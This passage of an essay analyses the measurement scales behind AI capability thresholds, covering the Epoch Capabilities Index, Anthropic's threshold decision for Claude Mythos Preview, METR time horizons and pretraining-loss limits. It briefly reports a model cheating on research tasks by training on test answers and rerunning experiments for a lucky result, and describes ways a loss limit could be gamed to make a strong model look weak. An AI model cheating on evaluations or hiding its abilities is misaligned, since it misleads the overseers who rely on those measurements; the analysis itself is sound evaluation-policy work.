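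*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a family of curves that sets the zero of ability at complete ignorance of a subject and allows a test taker to be at that point. The paper argues that this zero is enough to justify statements such as "twice as far from ignorance", but those statements also require equal intervals above zero. If we squared every length, zero would stay where it was, but a plank twice as long as another would get a number four times as large.

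Odds may also be the wrong quantity for a safety framework, because the same change in odds can have very different effects on the expected number of successful attacks. Doubling odds of 1 to 99 raises the success rate from 1% to about 2%, which nearly doubles that number, while doubling odds of 1 to 1 raises the rate from 50% to 67%, which increases the number by only a third. If the test closely reproduces the attack, the probability of success is more useful, and estimating it requires no theory of latent ability.

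### Scales built from task demands

Another approach bases an item's difficulty on what the task requires instead of on how other models did on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions. The paper plots each model's pass rate against the level of demand and defines the model's ability as the level at which it passes half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike a fitted θ, this figure doesn't change when someone adds new models to the analysis.

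Zhou and colleagues claim that their scales are ratio scales, on which an item at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. They acknowledge that the annotations are ordinal. The spacing between levels comes from a rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people can solve an item at each level as at the level below.

This rule makes the level a logarithm, and it supports at most equal intervals. If the researchers had used a better-educated population, in which ten times as many people could solve each item, levels 6 and 3 would become 5 and 2. The difference would still be 3, but the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.5. Zhou and colleagues also say that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. That is inconsistent with the logistic curves they fit, because the log-odds on those curves fall by the same amount with each level and reach zero at the model's ability, while repeated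 halving never reaches zero.

The work has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, and several of the same researchers have tried to put the levels on a firmer basis. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that nobody had calibrated the original levels to a population, either within or across abilities. They define the level as

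L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would solve the item and B is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. The base matters a great deal. If B were 10 for knowledge and 3 for reasoning, level 4 would mean one person in 10,000 for knowledge but one in 81 for reasoning.

No test has sampled the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate p from results for smaller groups, such as pupils who took international school tests. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and reported low errors for the best prompts. They still describe the scales as ratio scales.

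Even a scale perfectly calibrated to rarity would not have equal intervals of ability, because rarity isn't proportional to amount. Height shows this because we can measure it independently, which nobody can do for reasoning. If men's heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, going from the tallest 1 in 10 to the tallest 1 in 100 takes 7.3 cm. The next tenfold step takes 5.3 cm, and the one after that 4.4 cm. Each step is one level in rarity, but the levels get closer together in centimeters.

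*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures difficulty in bits, without reference to human populations. In its test, models continue a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", by finding the rule behind it (Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy). An item's difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest known description of the rule, given the visible terms, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry it out. The length depends on the probability a reference language model assigns to the description's wording. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the theoretical limit on how long a search for the rule could take.

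A bit is therefore a much clearer unit than a level or a logit, and testers can use it to estimate an item's difficulty before any model can solve the item. Hernández-Orallo claims that this scale, too, is a ratio scale. But the underlying theory guarantees only that the complexities assigned by two reference machines agree to within an additive constant, which can be large. If changing the machine added 10 bits to every item, items of 20 and 10 bits would become 30 and 20, and the first would no longer be twice as difficult as the second.

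The experimental evidence so far supports the order of the items more than their spacing. Across twelve models, difficulty had a Spearman correlation of −0.79 with performance. Spearman correlations use only ranks, so squaring every difficulty would not change this figure. The case for equal intervals rests on the theory of search, and a developer would still have to find out how much a model's dangerous capability changes with each bit.

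## Capability indices and the threshold for automated AI research

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to judge whether AI progress has doubled. The company checks whether scores are rising faster for its newest models than they did for earlier ones.

### How Epoch AI calculates the index

The ECI applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

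expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, the equivalent of an item's discrimination.

Epoch AI stretches and shifts the fitted capabilities so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

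The numbers 130 and 150 were chosen only for convenience. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models gained about 0.6 original units of C per year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Those two models are now 12.4 points apart, so an original unit equals about 20 points. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a 20-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to 73%.

The data are sparse, and some come from developers, who may publish only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also warns that some developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that a model with one great strength can get a low score. For this reason it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

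The choice of benchmarks may matter more. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, and benchmark designers usually write tasks that current models pass some of the time. Designers also tend to test the skills that developers are working on. If developers focus on programming and designers respond with new programming benchmarks, the index could rise faster even if the rate of progress in other skills stays the same.

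Each new batch of results also changes the fit, which changes the scores of models even if their own results are the same. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the data Epoch AI published in 2026, they scored 153.1 and 153.3. With a cut score of 153.5, Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the threshold and later dropped back below it. The order of the two models also changed, so the update did more than rescale the scores. A safety framework that used the ECI would therefore have to specify a version of the data as well as a cut score.

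### Scores and trend

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

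All five set a record on release. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record has since risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the record would have risen from Fable 5's 162.5 in June to only about 168. It actually rose at a rate of 27 points a year, almost twice the trend. But that rate could be anywhere from 20 points a year, if Fable 5's true score was at the top of its interval, to 35, if it was at the bottom. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in Fable 5.2's score.

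The index had already started rising faster once. Dividing 14 by 6 gives a slope ratio of 2.3, though this isn't strictly a before-and-after comparison, because some of the non-reasoning models came out after September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of the best scores put the break in April 2024 and found an acceleration of 90%, or a slope ratio of 1.9. A developer with a threshold of 2 could have been above or below it, depending on the analysis. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

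### The slope ratio depends on the scale

Suppose a developer's best model scores 130, then 137 six months later, and 151 six months after that. The gains are 7 and 14 points, so the slope ratio is 2. The table shows the ratio when the developer rescales these scores, x.

| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| exp(x/10), relative to the first model | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
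| log(x − 120) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Doubling every 5 points, relative to the first model | 1.6 | 15.7 | 9.6 |

All four scales rank the models in the same order, but progress barely accelerates on the logarithmic scale and becomes almost ten times as fast on the last scale. Even steady progress from 130 to 137 to 144 has a slope ratio of 2.0 on the exponential scale.

The last scale has practical relevance. Epoch AI reports that, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model can complete with a stated probability. Measuring progress in hours of human work would have shown a far larger acceleration than using the index.

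The slope ratio is therefore meaningful only if equal gains in the index represent equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the assumed curve, as Lewis points out.

For its threshold, Anthropic measures progress by the logarithm of the combined gain from compute and better algorithms, so a suitable index would rise by the same amount whenever this gain increases by the same factor. Anthropic could test an index for this by training small and large models with the same methods and checking whether ten times as much compute adds as many points at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

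### The Claude Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, was the company's first to use its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI. As in the July version, a model could meet the automated research threshold of the time either by replacing Anthropic's researchers or by dramatically accelerating progress. But Anthropic counted only acceleration attributable to AI, whereas under the July wording automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

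Anthropic had previously relied on a set of research tasks to rule the capability out. By April these tasks were too easy. Mythos Preview made low-level chip code run 399 times as fast, and a 300-fold speedup was equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. It also exceeded the 40-hour mark in a forecasting task, but not in a compiler-writing task, where it passed 77% of the complex tests and the mark was 90%. In two of the tasks it found new ways to cheat, once by training its forecasting model on the test answers. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores and did not use the tasks for its decision.

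The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only its models that had set a new high score. It then fitted two straight lines to their scores over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

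The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

The ratio is unstable because the later line depends on very few models and on when the company released them. Suppose the old trend was 16 points a year and a new model scores eight points more than its predecessor. If it comes out two months after its predecessor, the new rate is 48 points a year and the slope ratio is 3. If the company delays the release by a month, the new rate is 32 points a year and the ratio is 2.

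Anthropic also acknowledges that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the model's score. It found that the slope ratio was relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models, but reports that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. To estimate the uncertainty in each score, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This probably makes the error bars too narrow. If the index were a simple average, results from random 80% subsets would vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks of the original size.

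Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upward, but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It gave four reasons:

- Its researchers said in interviews that they had made the advances behind the bend without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the advances are secret. It gave outside reviewers more detail.
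- Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.
- Greater productivity does not speed up overall progress by the same factor, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas.
- Employees had credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks, but on investigation these were smaller than they had seemed, or the model had carried out a human's plan.

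The second reason is correct, but it also means that a developer can't use the slope ratio to get a warning about the model it is assessing.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It says the main reason was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model finished optimizing some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. One of 18 employees surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. In an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

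### How much a more productive researcher speeds up progress

Anthropic's argument about productivity depends on an uncertain estimate. In an informal poll with 130 responses, employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what employees estimated.

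Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what a fourfold productivity gain means. On a straightforward reading, it means Anthropic would be indifferent between having the AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. The author, Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that this speedup would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is much closer to the threshold.

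If progress is proportional to some power of productivity, we can compare the two estimates. Doubling progress with a 40-fold uplift implies a power of 0.19, while Greenblatt's estimate implies 0.40.

| Productivity uplift | Overall progress, Anthropic's estimate | Overall progress, Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.75× |
| 5.6× | 1.4× | 2× |
| 40× | 2× | 4.4× |

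The power matters more than the exact uplift here. An uplift of 5.6 would meet the threshold under Greenblatt's estimate of the power but fall far short of it under Anthropic's.

The uplift itself may have been lower than four. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 2.33 to 2.66 from the growth in Anthropic's code output, assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Even this could be too high, because AI may write wordier code than people, and employees may use AI for code that wasn't worth writing before. METR considers an uplift above 2 consistent with Anthropic's statement that its overall progress had sped up by much less than that.

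### A jump or a faster trend

Scores from two models aren't enough to tell whether progress has accelerated or jumped once and then resumed its old pace. Suppose the old trend was 14 points a year, one new model adds an extra 6 points, and progress then continues at 14 points a year. The table gives the slope ratio measured from the last model before the jump.

| Time since that model | Total gain | Points per year | Slope ratio |
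|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.3 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 13 | 26 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 20 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 34 | 17 | 1.2 |

For the first few months, a single jump can look like a doubling of progress or more.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was an early sign of a jump. In its system card, Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 1.0 point above the trend up to Opus 4.6, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But this was weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview had accelerated research, since employees had been using it for only about seven weeks. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not enter the slope ratio.

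The summer's models were better evidence. In July Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and that it did not cross the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, gave AECI scores of 159.5 for Mythos 5, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. The scores rose at a rate of about 11 points a year, slightly below the old trend. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was "a one-time event" that had raised the trend line without making it steeper.

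The scores fit this conclusion, but they can't rule out a faster trend. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, while the gain since Mythos 5 was only 2.5 points. Refitting the index can change scores by almost as much. Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.3 in June, and compared with that older score, Mythos 5.1 gained only 0.7 points.

The September card also reports a test in which a model receives a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and has to diagnose real problems that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. METR tested the same model and suspected that it could not fully automate or drastically accelerate AI research. The model was impressive at tasks with clear, continuous measures of success, but below expert level in open-ended research.

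### Competing explanations for the bend

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautions that Mythos Preview is a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. Growth in compute could double the rate of progress even if AI contributed nothing. In the example from Anthropic's policy, where doubled progress means a combined gain of 81 instead of 9, it would be enough for compute to grow 27-fold in a year instead of threefold while algorithms improved as usual.

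Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. On the public ECI, Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind the best model when it came out in November 2025, and Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026. Between those releases, Anthropic's best public score rose at about 23 points a year, compared with about 17 for the best score from any company. A company that looks only at its own models would count this catching up as acceleration.

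The blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the bend is a delayed effect of reinforcement learning, on which companies had been spending more since 2024. If so, the faster pace could end once further spending brings smaller gains, whereas a feedback loop in which AI improves AI would tend to strengthen.

Epoch AI's findings fit this explanation. It detected acceleration in three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. But AI that automates research might also make its fastest gains in programming and mathematics, so the findings don't rule out that explanation. Automation could also speed up reinforcement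 learning research, in which case both explanations would be partly true.

More frequent measurements would help detect acceleration, but not explain it. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. They simulated a single, abrupt change, and a gradual one might take longer to detect. To identify the cause, a developer would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, for example by giving some research teams less access to AI than others and comparing their results. Such an experiment would put a company at a disadvantage in a race, and it would miss any benefits that spread from one team to another.

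The same problem arises when the index rises at its usual pace, because research could be getting harder while AI makes up the difference by doing a growing share of the work. In April Anthropic reasoned that if it saw no overall acceleration, it could be reasonably sure that there was no acceleration from AI either. But in September it wrote that its use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". That would not count as a doubling under Anthropic's policy, but it could be an early stage of the feedback loop that the threshold is meant to detect.

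## Time horizons, pretraining loss and compute as threshold measures

A point on a capability index has no meaning outside the index, so Epoch AI could choose 130 and 150 for convenience. Three other measures have units that don't depend on a fitted scale. A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, pretraining loss is an average of log probabilities, and compute is a count of arithmetic operations. All three have a true zero, so one model's value can meaningfully be twice another's. But a developer that sets a threshold also needs models with longer horizons, lower losses or more compute to be more dangerous, and that doesn't follow from the units.

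### A logistic curve over working time

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. This length is the time the task takes a human professional, and the AI usually takes much less.

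The curve is an item response model in which METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of human working time:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln H − ln t))

H is the model's 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and β is the slope, which measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each model has its own slope here, whereas the two-parameter formula gives each item its own slope.

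Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on a 4-hour task and 4 to 1 on a 1-hour task. Dividing the task length by four multiplies the odds by four, so β is 1 and the formula simplifies to P = H / (H + t).

| Human working time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
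| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 40 hours | 1 to 10 | 9% |

A model with a 4-hour horizon can therefore be a threat on a 16-hour task. Real models have similar curves. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8 and a 20% chance of success on tasks of about 12.5 hours.

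How useful a 20% chance of success is to an attacker depends on whether the model fails the same tasks every time, as with any average pass rate. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Steady progress that looks exponential

When β is 1, a model's ability in logits is the logarithm of its horizon. If ability rises linearly by 0.69 logits every seven months, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every seven months, because e^0.69 is about 2. A model with a 1-hour horizon would have successors with horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours.

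Measured in hours, the gains in this example are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so progress would seem to double every seven months even though the underlying trend had not changed.

Each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in difficulty only if a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* with 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in the flat part of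 the curve, where a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon considerably.

### Results at the edge of the task suite

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and the estimates became very imprecise.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
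| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026). METR added that its intervals had usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and were widening as the tasks became too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6, and the website tokenfeed gives those for Mythos Preview. METR added Mythos Preview to its page on May 8, 2026, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It had tested an early version of the model. Barry, in an online comment, describes that version as notably less capable than the one Anthropic announced in April.

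A cut score of 20 hours would have fallen inside all three intervals, so METR could not have said with confidence whether any of these models had crossed it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. According to tokenfeed, only five of the 228 tasks were at the upper end of the range. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. When horizons were shorter, *How to game the METR plot* complained that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered for the best models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which developers train their models to do for commercial reasons anyway.

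On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. The original paper had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The number of doublings per year has therefore risen by a factor of 1.9, just short of the factor of 2 in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. At the new pace, the interval for Mythos Preview covers about ten months of progress.

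### What an hour on the suite is worth

If METR's contractors all took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found roughly this pattern after reanalyzing the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts lengthened them by 28–47%.

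A developer can therefore have more confidence in a threshold based on the doubling time than in one based on a number of hours. With a cut score of 40 hours, an error of a factor of 2.3 could mean that the true horizon at the crossing was as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. But the doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical expert, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

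The larger problem is that an hour on METR's suite may not correspond to an hour of the work a threshold covers. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people who set the human times were new to each task, so METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

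Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with the horizons OpenAI and Google had reported for their models on real internal work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. Even so, if a developer sets a cut score of 40 hours because a dangerous project would take an expert 40 hours, that cut score is probably too low for messy research, though it might be about right or even too high for a cyberattack that resembles METR's puzzles.

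### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

A developer can measure pretraining loss without hiring anyone to do tasks. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of p is 37% (e^−0.99), and a loss of 0.76 means that it is 47%.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses for the first time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

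GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI 2.7 years at the old rate and takes less than five months at the new one.

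OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Ord's concern and describes such an artifact as possible but unlikely.

A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which no model can reach because nobody can predict every word that people write. The lowest possible loss is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the avoidable error a given improvement removes. If this floor were 0.5, going from 0.9 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.6, the same step would remove two thirds. Loss can therefore be on a ratio scale without measuring on a ratio scale how close a model is to the best possible prediction, let alone how dangerous it is. Pachocki lists the unknown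 floor among the proposal's difficulties, along with the lack of a clear link between a loss and any test that a developer could act on. OpenAI found out only afterward that the mathematics results had arrived at a loss of about 0.76. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to relying on it to set a limit. His first objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

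Four OpenAI models illustrate this. The Japanese news site oaoage gives their losses and AECI scores in *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026). The last two columns show what would have happened under two hypothetical limits.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Loss limit of 0.89 | Index limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
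| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |

Changing the loss limit doesn't help, because any limit that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5, and any limit that stops o1 stops all four models, including GPT-4o. Loss and the index rank the models differently, so no rescaling of loss could turn it into the index.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. These differences are unlikely to be noise in the index, because GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, while refitting the AECI moved Claude Mythos 5 by less than two points.

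Pachocki had already conceded that pretraining loss does not reflect advances made outside pretraining. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. A loss limit just below GPT-4's level would have let OpenAI release almost every model of that period.

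But it may make sense for a loss limit to stop GPT-4.5 before o3, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and may produce a more capable model if it starts from a better one. How much this matters depends on whether developers still need better pretrained models to make dangerous ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher with more reinforcement learning.

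### Making a strong model look weak

Developers usually want high scores, so evaluators watch for ways of inflating them. A loss limit reverses this incentive, because a company that wants to keep training would benefit from a worse result. For example, if the test text leaked into the training data, the company would reach the limit sooner.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the test would make its loss infinite. An auditor would notice this at once. A milder version might teach the model to give a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to one unimportant token that makes up 1% of the test text. The loss on that token would be about 46, which would add 0.01 × 46 = 0.46 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then appear to have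 a loss of about 1.2, worse than GPT-3.5, while losing almost none of its ability.

A company could also raise its loss without meaning to. Suppose the −ln p values for a passage add up to 90. The loss is 0.75 if the company's software splits the passage into 120 tokens, but 0.90 if it splits it into 100. OpenAI changed how it splits text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the problem.

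Different companies' pretraining losses are not comparable, because each company tests on different text. OpenAI uses its own codebase, and oaoage reports that Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable. Code full of standard phrases leaves less room for improvement than original code, so the same advance could lower one company's loss by more than another's. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. Deliberate manipulation seems harder to prevent, since auditors would have to read the training methods and perhaps retrain the model to recover any ability the company had hidden.

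### Would a loss limit do more good than harm?

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is more serious than the objection that the limit is incomplete, because it means the limit could make AI more dangerous. How much more dangerous depends on how much extra reinforcement learning the limit would cause. Companies already have strong reasons to do as much of it as they can use, but a limit would free compute they now spend on larger pretraining runs.

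Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit prevented them from using at full scale. Capabilities could then rise very quickly if someone stole the methods or the companies lifted the limit, so Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into such methods. They still favor a loss limit, even on its own, if a reasonable third party administers it. They think it would still slow progress, that companies could amend it as its faults emerged, and that it would set a common standard to which the companies could add limits on later training.

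Another advantage of loss is that a developer can follow it during pretraining and stop partway through, whereas the AECI and the time horizon require a finished model. Loss can also show improvement while pass rates are still near zero. Du and colleagues found that several exam scores began to rise only once loss fell to a particular level. This gives some reason to expect that dangerous capabilities might do the same, although a developer would have to find the relevant loss for each one.

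This makes loss much better suited to deciding when to test a model than to declaring it safe. A developer that reached a loss of 0.70 could pause and run evaluations, but a developer still at 0.80 could not conclude that its model lacked a dangerous capability, because o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Kaplan, too, would keep loss as one of several measures. According to 凤凰网, the others would be the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

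### Compute

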